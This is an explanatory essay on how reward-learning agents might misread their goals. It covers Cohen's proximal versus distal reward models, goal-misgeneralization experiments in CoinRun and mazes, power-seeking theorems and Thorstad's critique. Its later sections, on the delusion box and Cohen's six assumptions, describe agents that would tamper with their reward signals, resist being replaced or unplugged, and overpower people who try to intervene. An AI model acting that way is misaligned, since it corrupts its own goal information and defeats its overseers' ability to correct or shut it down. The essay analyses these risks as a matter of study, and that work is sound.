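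The agent would act very differently under the two models. If its reward depends on what the box displays, it can raise the reward only by improving the world, but if the reward depends on what the camera sees, putting a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera works just as well. An agent that is unsure which model is right may have a reason to test them, depending on how much it would lose by doing so.

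### When does a preference for simplicity help?

When two models assign the same probability to an agent's percepts, those percepts don't change the odds between them, so the odds depend only on the prior. In AIXI's prior, each extra bit in a model's description halves its weight, so a large enough difference in length can make the agent strongly favor the shorter model before any percepts arrive.

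Cohen's example is an agent that has only ever seen chess. Its distal model is "I get reward when I win". Its proximal model has to describe a planet, a computer there that simulates chess games, and a reward that depends on whether the computer records a win. If this longer description takes a thousand extra bits, the prior odds are about 10³⁰¹ to 1 in favour of the distal model. It would also be hard to find pawn moves for which the two models predict different rewards. The proximal model remains unrefuted, but the agent has no reason to use any moves to test it.

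The advantage shrinks when the agent's work requires it to understand computers and cameras. Its world-model then already includes the box, the camera and the wire, because the agent needs them to predict other things. The two models of reward differ only in which of these parts they refer to. If picking out the camera takes three more bits than picking out the box, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the distal model, and if it takes three fewer, they are 8 to 1 against. Cohen assumes only that the distal model won't start out vastly more probable than the proximal one. He accepts that whether this is true can depend on the agent and on the setting it is in.

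A very simple heating program might model temperature as a single number, which would leave it unable to represent the difference between the room's temperature and the thermometer's. The ambiguity appears only when the program adopts a better model that separates them, just as "the room is warm" became ambiguous once the program distinguished the floor from the ceiling.

Cohen also argues that an agent that dismissed the proximal model without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses, and that this dogmatism would make it less capable in general. This is the weaker part of his case, because a bias against one kind of hypothesis about reward needn't spread to hypotheses about chemistry or traffic. But to build in such a narrow bias, designers would have to recognise which parts of a learned world-model describe how reward is delivered. This is close to the matching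 problem Hibbard left for others to solve.

### Can designers label the false readings?

As a remedy, Cohen's interviewers suggest that designers could cover the camera with a sheet of paper a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards are not real examples. In the house, the designers could put a mug of tea by the thermometer and press an "ignore" button.

How much the button helps depends on what the program does with its signal. If pressing the button merely deletes that round's reward from the record, even the plain proximal model still fits, because nothing in the record contradicts it. If pressing it tells the program that the true reward differs from the number on the paper, the plain model fails. Cohen points out that a slightly longer model then fits, in which the reward is the number the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button and zero when somebody is.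 If the designers instead type in the correct reward, the agent can adopt a model in which the reward is whatever the camera or the keyboard delivers.

Labels can still shift the odds toward the distal model, because the surviving proximal model is longer. If the clause about the button adds five bits, prior odds of 9 to 1 become 288 to 1. Cohen thinks designers might be able to add such complications until the agent ignored the proximal model completely, and he would like research on whether this is reasonable. The labelling would also have to be nearly complete, because a single mug of tea that the designers overlook counts against the distal model, as it did above.

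### The problem of distal content

Cohen borrowed his terms from the *problem of distal content* in the philosophy of mind. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates the problem with a snake. A snake causes a snake-shaped image on the retina, and the image causes a mental state. Philosophers want to know why that state represents the snake rather than the image, which is the nearer cause.

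Every link in the chain is a cause, so saying that a mental state is about its cause doesn't settle which link it is about. Causal theories also face the *disjunction problem*. If both dogs and blows to the head produce a certain mental state, the theory has to explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces one well-known answer to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who proposed that the wrong causes depend on the right one but not vice versa. Blows to the head produce the "dog" state only because dogs do, but dogs would produce it even if blows to the head didn't.

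For the heating program, a test of this kind seems to favour the thermometer. A warm room produces a point only by warming the thermometer, while a warm thermometer produces one even in a cold room. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examine eight basic theories that define content purely by causes and probabilities, along with 240 hybrids of them, and find that none solves both the disjunction problem and the problem of distal content.

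Another proposal, published by Schulte in 2018, relies on *constancy mechanisms*, which keep a perception stable while the signals at the senses change. A person who walks away from you doesn't seem to shrink, although their image on your retina does. Schulte argues that a perception can be about a distant object only if such a mechanism produces it, and he adds two further conditions. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that a core part of this account narrows a 1986 proposal by Fred Dretske without argument, and that one of the added conditions is ad hoc. A heating program could have something like a constancy mechanism if it combined several thermometers and kept its estimate of the room's temperature steady when a mug of tea affected one of them. This would help it detect whether the room was warm, but it would still have to learn whether warmth was what earned the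 points.

*Teleosemantic* theories define what a signal is about by its function, which is what it is supposed to indicate. The designers installed the thermometer to measure the room's temperature, so its reading is about the room even when someone has put tea beside it. This is a sensible account of what the reading means, but the agent has to predict when points will arrive, and the proximal model does that at least as well. An agent built to care about the designers' intentions would still have to learn them from percepts.

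### Coins at the end of the level

Two goals can also earn the same reward throughout training when there is no doubt about the sensor. The best-known experiments on this use CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and the coin is at the far right, with deadly obstacles in between. The coin is the only source of reward, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every level.

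In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new environment keeps its abilities but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. They distinguish it from a failure of ability, such as dying or getting stuck.

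An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so a success rate means little without a baseline. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that ignored the coin. The paper suggests that even this small difference may exist only because the standard agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

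More varied training levels largely solved the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that if the coins in training were spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent could then find coins anywhere. In Bayesian terms, the agent's percepts in these levels had different probabilities under the two hypotheses, so they could change the hypotheses' relative odds.

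Neural networks don't always respond to such evidence as a Bayesian agent would. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the position of the cheese within a region around the corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, although the cheese was often outside the corner itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tried to make better use of rare informative levels in a similar maze. Its training methods favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which gives more weight to levels where the cheese is away from the corner. In some cases this prevented the failure, while random sampling of levels led to low scores on the test mazes.

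When the training data fit two goals equally well, the network's own biases determine which one the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, with rewards that did not favour colour over shape. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these choices more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned one and then a second. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Each agent's choices were mostly consistent with a single ranking of the objects. When the researchers calculated one score per object for each agent, the scores correctly predicted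 which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation.

Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, so it would be unwise to assume that all networks share the same bias. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could substantially change the agents' final preferences. The order in which a network learned its goals can therefore act as part of its prior, whereas under Bayes' rule the order of the evidence does not affect the posterior.

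Cohen regards goal misgeneralization as a failure to keep an open mind about the goal. When the coin moves, a capable agent should try whichever goal seems more plausible and change its behavior if no reward comes. He acknowledges that agents in some of these experiments may be unable to do this because they no longer receive rewards during the test. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what a policy retains from training, but weak evidence about an advanced agent that keeps learning. The 2023 paper did test an agent that kept learning in the new levels, though without reward information. That agent sometimes went back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

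*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. The comparison is reasonable, because in both cases two goals agree throughout training. The cases differ in which goal is rewarded once the two disagree. An agent that is rewarded for a coin in the middle of a level learns the goal its designers intended, while an agent that earns a point for a mug of tea in a cold room learns the unintended goal.

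### Inferring goals from what people do

Value learners and assistance robots use human behavior as evidence, and Cohen finds the same two models in their case. Some machine has to record people's actions and pass them to the agent. Under a distal model, people acted to bring about things they want. Under a proximal model, they acted so that the machine would record human-like actions, which every recorded action achieved. Cohen grants that an agent may be somewhat more likely to find this proximal model implausible from the start.

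Even if the agent saw a person's every action perfectly, it would still have a large gap in its knowledge of what the person wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains a person's behavior with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational planner would choose the best actions, but people forget things, put them off and make mistakes, so the agent has to infer the planner as well.

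Suppose the occupant turns on the heater whenever the room falls below 18 degrees. They may want warmth and choose well, want to be cold and always choose the worst action for that purpose, or want nothing and follow the rule. All three explanations predict the same action in every situation, so watching the occupant can't change the odds between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough for the agent to work out what the occupant wants. Suppose the shortest program for the occupant's policy is L bits long. The explanation "wants nothing and follows this policy" then takes L bits plus a small constant. No explanation can be much shorter than L bits, because running a planner on a reward function also produces the policy. The empty explanation is therefore within a fixed number of bits of the simplest one possible. The perverse explanation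 is also short, because reversing the sign of a reward function and having the planner pick the worst action instead of the best adds only a few bits. An accurate account of a person's wants, habits and errors may well be longer than either.

The agent therefore needs assumptions about how people choose, and these must come from something other than people's behavior. One such assumption was the rule that an open window counts as evidence for 17 degrees. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, often successfully. The theorem doesn't rule out good inferences from reasonable assumptions, but it means the designers have to supply those assumptions.

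### Means that look like ends

Even a sensible person's choices can mislead an agent about what that person wants. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health. Similarly, an occupant who turns on the heater may want a warm room or dry laundry.

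Rewards are often learned from people's choices between two short stretches of behavior, on the assumption that people prefer the stretch containing more reward. But people also consider the state in which each stretch ends. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the *value* of the final state, which is the reward a person expects to follow from it. They prove that if people choose this way between single steps, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the method learns the value function in place of the reward function. The learned function then rewards a useful means as if it were fully desirable in itself. With longer stretches, the method learns a mixture of the reward and value functions.

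Their main example shows how much damage a slight mixture can do. An agent starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. In each round it can try to move on, with a small probability of success. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or continue to the goal. Reaching the goal earns the agent a large reward and sends it back to the start.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the chance of moving on is 1%. A full cycle takes 102 rounds on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per round. Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 points. Under this function, staying there earns 5 per round, while the full cycle earns only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state, where the person's true reward is −1 in every round, the worst average any policy can have. Marklund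 and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however small, leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a character has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. The function gave points for being close to success, and completing the level would have ended the game.

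An agent can treat a means as an end even when its reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with chests and keys, where each key opened one chest and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce, so collecting every one increased the agent's reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

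Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example, and that their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble mainly where the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat. A warm room doesn't fit that description, because the heating program can keep it warm for as long as the occupant likes. Dry laundry fits better, because once the clothes are dry, the program has to wait for the next wash but can keep running the heater all week.

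## How far can an observer predict what such an agent will do?

Someone who has read all the code of a program that learns how to heat a room may be unable to predict which switch it will press tomorrow, but may still predict confidently that the room will be warm. The reliability of either prediction depends on what the observer knows about the program, its starting assumptions and its surroundings.

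### What does the observer need to know?

Suppose the heating program has the wiring diagram, and the heater and thermometer never fail. Its choices then depend only on its code and the room's starting state, so an observer who has both can repeat its calculation and get the same actions, though this may take a lot of work. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether one could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its computations on paper. In principle one could, but the calculation would be a very slow copy of Deep Blue. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that anyone who could foresee the moves unaided could play chess as well as Deep Blue.

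When chance affects the environment, an observer needs more than the program's policy to predict its actions, even when the program knows all the rules. In the room that the sun sometimes warms, she can work out the whole policy in advance, but she must also know whether the sun is out to predict the program's action in the second round.

To predict the future actions of a program that has to learn, an observer needs to know its prior, the true environment and the percepts it will receive. Learning doesn't make the program's policy uncertain. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that a Bayesian agent that discounts rewards consistently doesn't change its plan for a history when it reaches that history. An observer with the full code, including the prior and the rule for breaking ties, can therefore work out what the program would do after a cold reading before it receives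 one. If she also has a record of all its actions and percepts, she can compute its next action without knowing how the house is wired.

To predict further ahead, the observer needs to know the environment, because it determines the coming percepts. If the thermometer is noisy, even then she can predict only the probability of each action. Suppose the program gives each wiring a probability of one half and presses left first, in a house where the left switch does run the heater. If the thermometer is right 80% of the time, there is a 20% chance that a false cold reading will make the program press right next, and an 80% chance that it will press left again.

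An observer who knows only that a program is an ideal Bayesian agent that maximises reward can't predict which actions it will take. The observer must also know the agent's prior. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, and Leike and Hutter prove that it can be any policy at all if AIXI counts rewards for only a fixed number of rounds.

With a reliable thermometer, the program that tries left first and checks the result keeps pressing left in the left-switch house and changes to right in the right-switch house. Both copies run the same code and warm the room, but they end up pressing different switches, so an observer who knows the code must also know which house the program is in to predict the switch it will settle on.

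| What the observer knows | First action | Switch from round 2 on | Room from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program wants warmth and learns from one trial | Unknown | Unknown | Warm |
| The program's code as well | Left | Left or right, equally likely | Warm |
| The code and the wiring | Left | The one that runs the heater | Warm |

### Predicting results without predicting actions

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, says he doesn't know what moves the chess champion Garry Kasparov would make against a weaker grandmaster. He could only guess the best move using his own limited skill, so his guess would be the same for either player. But he believes Kasparov is the better player, so he gives more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

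An observer playing chess against Deep Blue can't derive her prediction that it will win from her probabilities for its individual moves. Arbital imagines a second opponent, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. If she can't tell 20 legal moves apart, she gives each one 5%, and RandomBlue picks one of the 20 at random. She assigns the same probabilities to both opponents' moves on every turn, but she expects to beat only RandomBlue. An unlikely move from Deep Blue suggests that the program has found something better than she had seen, while an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

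A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Belief in Intelligence* similarly compares Kasparov's chess game with a pinball machine. The probability of each bounce is enough to work out where the ball will end up, but predicting the result of Kasparov's game also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

In the two houses, too, an observer who doesn't know the wiring gives each switch a probability of one half from the second round on. A program that tossed a coin would fit those probabilities equally well, but it would warm the room only half the time. The learning program warms it more often because its choice depends on the wiring. If the observer is 90% sure that the left-hand switch runs the heater and then sees the learning program settle on the right-hand one, she should revise her view of the wiring. The coin-tossing program's choice is not evidence about the wiring, so if she sees it press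 the right-hand switch, she should still expect a cold room.

An agent can be unpredictable without being skilful. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes one that searches among options people find hard to follow, yet does worse than a person overall. Some skilful agents are also predictable, such as a perfect noughts and crosses player watched by someone who already knows the best play.

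### When do predictions of results fail?

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To predict their arrival, he has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. An agent in an unknown environment starts without the equivalent of the friend's knowledge of the city.

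The agent may have too little time to learn which actions serve its goal. If one of ten switches runs the heater and the program has no information about which one, the chance that the room is warm in the third round is only 30%, even with the best strategy. An observer can predict that the program will try a new switch each round until one works, but can predict less confidently whether the room will be warm.

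A poor prior can delay learning or prevent it. Suppose the program is 99% sure that the left switch runs the heater, but the house is wired the other way and the thermometer is right 80% of the time. Each cold reading after pressing left divides the odds in favour of "left" by four, and each false warm reading multiplies them by four. The program changes switches only after four more cold readings than warm ones. If it starts out 99.9999% sure, it needs ten more. With a dogmatic prior, it may never try the other switch. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can reduce AIXI's dependence on its prior. This would make long-run results easier to predict but individual actions harder, because they would also depend on random draws.

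An ambiguous goal causes a different kind of failure. If the program can't tell whether it earns points for a warm room or for a high thermometer reading, the observer can expect a high reading, but she can't be sure of a warm room. Greater ability doesn't make her more certain, because a more capable program is more likely to find a way to get a high reading without warming the room. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne consider this kind of case when they predict that advanced agents would interfere with the information they receive about their goals.

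### On-policy convergence

A Bayesian agent eventually makes accurate predictions about the actions it takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves this for any policy π that the agent follows and any true environment μ among its world-models:

V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0, with probability 1

V(π, μ) is the policy's true expected reward from the current history onwards. V(π, ξ) is the agent's estimate of that reward, averaged over its world-models. The convergence of the estimate to the true value as the agent follows π is called *on-policy value convergence*.

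The proof relies on the agent giving the true environment some prior probability w. Its weighted average of models then gives every sequence of percepts at least w times the sequence's true probability (a hundredth of it if w is 0.01). If the agent's forecasts stayed wrong forever, the probability it gave to the percepts it received would eventually fall below that limit. Its probabilities for future percepts therefore approach the true ones. Its estimates of expected reward also approach the true values, because when rewards lie between 0 and 1, expected rewards can't differ by more than the probabilities do.

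All of this concerns percepts that follow from the agent's own policy. Suppose the stove earns a point in 60% of rounds, and the program has to learn that rate. After a thousand rounds with the stove, its estimate will probably be within about 0.03 of the truth. If a short planning horizon has kept it from ever trying the boiler, it will still give the boiler its initial 0.3 chance of working, though the boiler may work perfectly. An agent can therefore predict the results of its own policy almost exactly without ever having tried a much better one.

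Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward can do better on this point. An *information-seeking agent* chooses the actions it expects to reduce its uncertainty about its world-models the most. One trial of the boiler would remove about 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so this agent would try it even with one round left. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* cites a result that such agents also learn the value of actions they don't take. An *entropy-seeking agent*, which prefers the percepts it finds hardest to predict, is easily distracted by noise. If it plans one round ahead, it will watch a display that shows a random 0 or 1 instead of trying the boiler, because each random digit counts as a full bit.

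### What does a good record show?

If a program has kept a room warm for a thousand rounds and conditions stay the same, an observer can reasonably expect a warm room tomorrow. A program that fails in 0.3% of rounds would have only about a 5% chance of going a thousand rounds without a failure. The record is much weaker evidence about situations that didn't arise in those rounds.

Two programs with identical records can act differently when conditions change. Both have used only the stove, which earns an average of 0.6 points per round. One knows that the boiler is broken. The other has the dogmatic prior, which assigns a 0.5 probability that using anything else ends all rewards, and otherwise gives the boiler the usual 0.3 chance of working. No amount of data from this period would reveal the difference between them. Then the stove deteriorates, and its average falls to 0.1. The first program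 still has no reason to try the boiler. For the second, with a long horizon, trying the boiler is now worth about 0.5 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 0.185 points per round, which is more than the stove's 0.1, so it switches.

An observer who infers an agent's character from its record is also learning from percepts, and she faces a similar limit. Her forecasts improve for the kinds of situation that recur, but not necessarily for new ones, such as when the program first gains access to its thermometer cable. She can learn more by staging unfamiliar situations, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin, but some are too dangerous or expensive to stage.

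### Which predictions hold whatever the agent has learned?

Some strategies are useful under almost any hypothesis about the environment. Arbital gives the example of a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. Someone who found it could guess that the cables carry power efficiently, even without knowing what the power is for. An observer can therefore be surer of an agent's intermediate strategies than of its final goal.

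For the heating program, a test with little downside is worthwhile if enough rounds remain to use the result. The program also has a reason to stay plugged in, because an unplugged computer can't press either switch. Both predictions hold in the left-switch and right-switch houses, so the observer can make them without knowing the wiring.

An observer's predictions still depend on the program's goal and its world-model. A program that doesn't know it runs on a computer has no reason to protect the plug. If the designers want to replace the program with a better controller, one whose goal is a warm room should let them, while one whose goal is its own future points has a reason to resist. The training method also matters. Q-learning, a common model-free method, rates each action on the assumption that the program will be free to choose the best action next time. This ignores the possibility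 that a person will override the program, so a program trained this way may have no incentive to prevent the override.

Testing actions can also leave an agent unable to act, as the theorem about asymptotically optimal agents showed, so an observer can't expect every capable agent to protect itself.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the idea of a generally useful strategy in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent always sees which of a finite number of states it is in, and its rewards depend on the state. It follows an optimal policy, meaning one that gets as much reward as the true rules allow, so in effect it knows its environment.

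They define a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest expected discounted reward available from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is the discount factor. E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

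Suppose the heating program's computer is off for good, on with the room warm, or on with the room cool. While the computer is on, the program can keep the room as it is or change it each round. Each of the three states has a random reward between 0 and 1. The "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number, and each "on" state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

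The theorem is about how many reward functions favour one set of outcomes over another. For example, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the states "off", "warm" and "cool" in six ways. A program that maximises its long-run average reward will end up in the state worth 3. That state is "off" in two of the six arrangements, so the program avoids being switched off in the other four. More generally, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The theorem requires that neither set overlaps with the agent's other useful outcomes.

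A shutdown that the agent can't reverse is a single outcome, so optimal agents avoid it under most arrangements when there are several alternatives. In Pac-Man, dying at once leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the result by raising the proven minimum share of arrangements that favour avoiding shutdown. In a small environment from the original paper, with three other states where the agent can stay forever, that minimum rises from half to three-quarters. The 2022 paper also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately optimal for Pac-Man.

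Turner and colleagues describe several limits to their results. Their result about average reward concerns where an agent ends up, so a robot may cross the middle of a room even if it tends not to stay there. In one of their environments, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. A version of the theorem that covers every discount factor requires symmetries that environments rarely have. They conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

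An agent that has to learn may not follow the optimal policy. If the heating program wrongly believes that pulling the plug turns on a better heater, it may prefer to be unplugged. Turner and colleagues leave partly observed environments and suboptimal policies to future work, though they expect their main conclusions to still hold. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

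### Does the theorem apply to trained systems?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem doesn't support predictions of catastrophe. Power would help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone that they will do so until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The theorem also defines power as the ability to achieve goals, which even an agent that wanted only to benefit humanity would seek.

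He also questions the theorem's way of counting options. In his "Dreamland" example, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. For the heating program, these could be a hundred screen savers. If the only other lasting states are "warm" and "cool", and all the rewards differ, a screen saver has the highest reward in 100 out of 102 cases. By the theorem's reasoning, entering the screen savers for good would now be optimal under most reward functions. But if a sensible agent would treat them all much like being switched off, an observer can predict little about what it will do from the number of states.

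Another objection is that the agent may not easily have ended up with the reassigned rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He doesn't think he could easily have had the opposite values, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most rearrangements of an agent's rewards would make it avoid shutdown, but this doesn't show that training could easily have produced any of them. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some arrangements may be more likely than others.

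Thorstad is right that the share of arrangements isn't a probability that a trained system will seek power. Estimating that probability would require knowing which goals training tends to produce, and his own evidence on that question is thin. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can recognise the moral problem when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do over a long task with real opportunities.

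An observer who knows the agent's goal doesn't need to count reward functions. For a program whose goal is a warm room, she can compare how many warm rounds it expects with the plug in and with the plug out. If it expects the room to go cold with the plug out, it has a reason to protect the plug. How far it will go depends on what else its goal includes and what it would have to give up to protect the plug.

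## Will the agent interfere with the signals that inform it of its goal?

A program that collects points for a warm room could earn them by warming the room, or it could act directly on whatever delivers the points. Researchers often call the second method *wireheading*. Rats did something similar in a 1954 experiment. They could press a button that stimulated the pleasure centre of their brains, and they forgot to eat and sleep. Whether an advanced agent would wirehead depends on how its designers define its goal, how it learns and how far ahead it plans.

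### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave an agent modelled closely on AIXI the ability to modify its own inputs. Their *delusion box* is a function that replaces each observation from the environment with another before the agent receives it. The box changes only what the agent observes, so a heating program using one could read 20 degrees every round while the room was freezing.

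Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent and argue that three of them would use the box. The first, a reinforcement-learning agent, maximises reward. If the heater warms the room in 80% of rounds, heating earns the program an average of 0.8 points per round, while the box earns it 1. Hibbard reports the general argument in the same form, with a constant reward of 1 inside the box and an average below 1 outside it. The second, a goal-seeking agent, tries to reach a goal as soon as possible, but its designers define that goal by the agent's observations. If the goal is a reading of 20 degrees, the box supplies it at once. The third, a prediction-seeking agent, tries to predict its next observation correctly, and a constant reading from the box is much easier to predict than readings from a real room with weather and open windows.

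A knowledge-seeking agent prefers observations that it can't yet predict. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), such an agent may prefer the real environment to a box that runs code supplied by the agent, because it can learn little from the box. But if the code could produce every observation at random with equal probability, the agent might find the box as interesting as the world, much as an entropy-seeking agent would watch a display of random digits. Ring and Orseau therefore claim only that knowledge-seeking agents won't consistently use the box.

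Hibbard points out that these arguments, though written formally, aren't complete proofs. An agent also has to learn what the box does before it can compare 1 with 0.8, and a dogmatic prior could keep it from ever trying it. But as the LessWrong page *Delusion box* explains, if an agent's utility depends only on its inputs, the box's effect on the outside world gives it no reason to refuse.

### The six assumptions

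Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't yet know what earns its reward. If it believes that a warm room does, a false temperature reading would seem useless to it. They argue that an advanced agent would interfere with the signal anyway, with catastrophic results. Their argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through on the podcast Hear This Idea.

Cohen has also estimated how likely each assumption is to fail. His estimates concern extremely advanced agents that plan over the long term, run by people who make no effort to prevent the argument from applying. He deliberately made the estimates more optimistic than his real views.

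| Assumption | Cohen's optimistic credence that it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as people do | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of such agents |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | 40% that it fails for at least 40%; 5% for at least 90% |
| 3. It has no large initial bias against the proximal model | 25% that it fails for at least 35%; 3% for at least 90% |
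| 4. It can cheaply test the proximal model against the distal one | 30% that it fails for at least 30%; 3% for at least 90% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
| 6. It can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

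One agent that satisfies all six assumptions could be enough for a catastrophe, so safety requires at least one assumption to fail for *every* advanced agent. Cohen gives that a 10% chance. He adds 20% for governments preventing dangerous agents by law, 28% for some smaller group stopping everyone else, and 3% for nobody being careless. The total is at most a 61% chance of survival, and so at least a 39% chance of catastrophe, if people deploy artificial general intelligence by 2070. This sum favours survival because it assumes that the four routes never overlap. But the figures are one researcher's judgement, and someone who doubts a single assumption for advanced agents in general could reach a very different total.

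### How the first four assumptions lead to interference

Suppose the heating program assigns a probability of 0.9 to the distal model, in which a warm room earns points, and 0.1 to the proximal model, in which a high reading earns points. Heating the room earns 0.8 points per round under both models. If the proximal model is right, the program could earn a full point per round by controlling the reading. A single round with a high reading and a cold room would show which model is right, but the program would earn nothing in that round if the distal model were right.

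Over n rounds, heating the room without testing is worth 0.8n. Testing first and then following the better model is worth

0.1 × n + 0.9 × 0.8(n − 1) = 0.82n − 0.72

The test is worthwhile if at least 37 rounds remain. If the program assigned the proximal model a probability of only one in a thousand, at least 3,997 rounds would have to remain. With the chess player's odds of 10³⁰¹ to 1 against the proximal model, no realistic number of rounds would be enough.

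The first assumption ensures that the program considers both models, and the second that it acts on a calculation like this one. The third ensures that the proximal model's probability isn't negligible, and the fourth that the program loses few points by testing. If people would respond to any test by switching the program off for good, it would lose every later point, so testing wouldn't be worthwhile. Cohen replies that what matters is the available test that loses the fewest points. Anyone who claims that every test would lose many points has to rule out all the exceptions, including those that only a very capable agent would think of.

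In the heating program's case, the test favours the proximal model, because the code awards points for the reading. Under the first four assumptions, then, the agent has interfered with its goal-information once, as an experiment, and now has a reason to do so again. An agent could also get the same evidence by accident, for example if someone left a mug of tea beside the thermometer, so deterring the agent from testing offers less protection than the argument's fourth step suggests.

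### From interference to catastrophe

If a heating program gives itself false readings, the room stays cold until somebody notices, switches the program off and repairs the thermometer. The program then stops receiving points, so if it plans far enough ahead, it has a reason either to leave the readings alone or to make sure that nobody can intervene. The fifth assumption implies that an advanced agent with a wide choice of actions probably has some way to secure its reward, and the sixth implies that people who tried to stop it would probably lose.

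One of Cohen's interviewers suggests that the agent might settle for much less, since securing its reward against everything would take a lot of energy. Cohen answers that people have reasons to save energy, but an agent doesn't if its goal doesn't include saving it. If the agent can reduce the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it will do so. It might even prepare for comets. People want to use some of the same energy to grow food, and this conflict over resources makes the outcome catastrophic.

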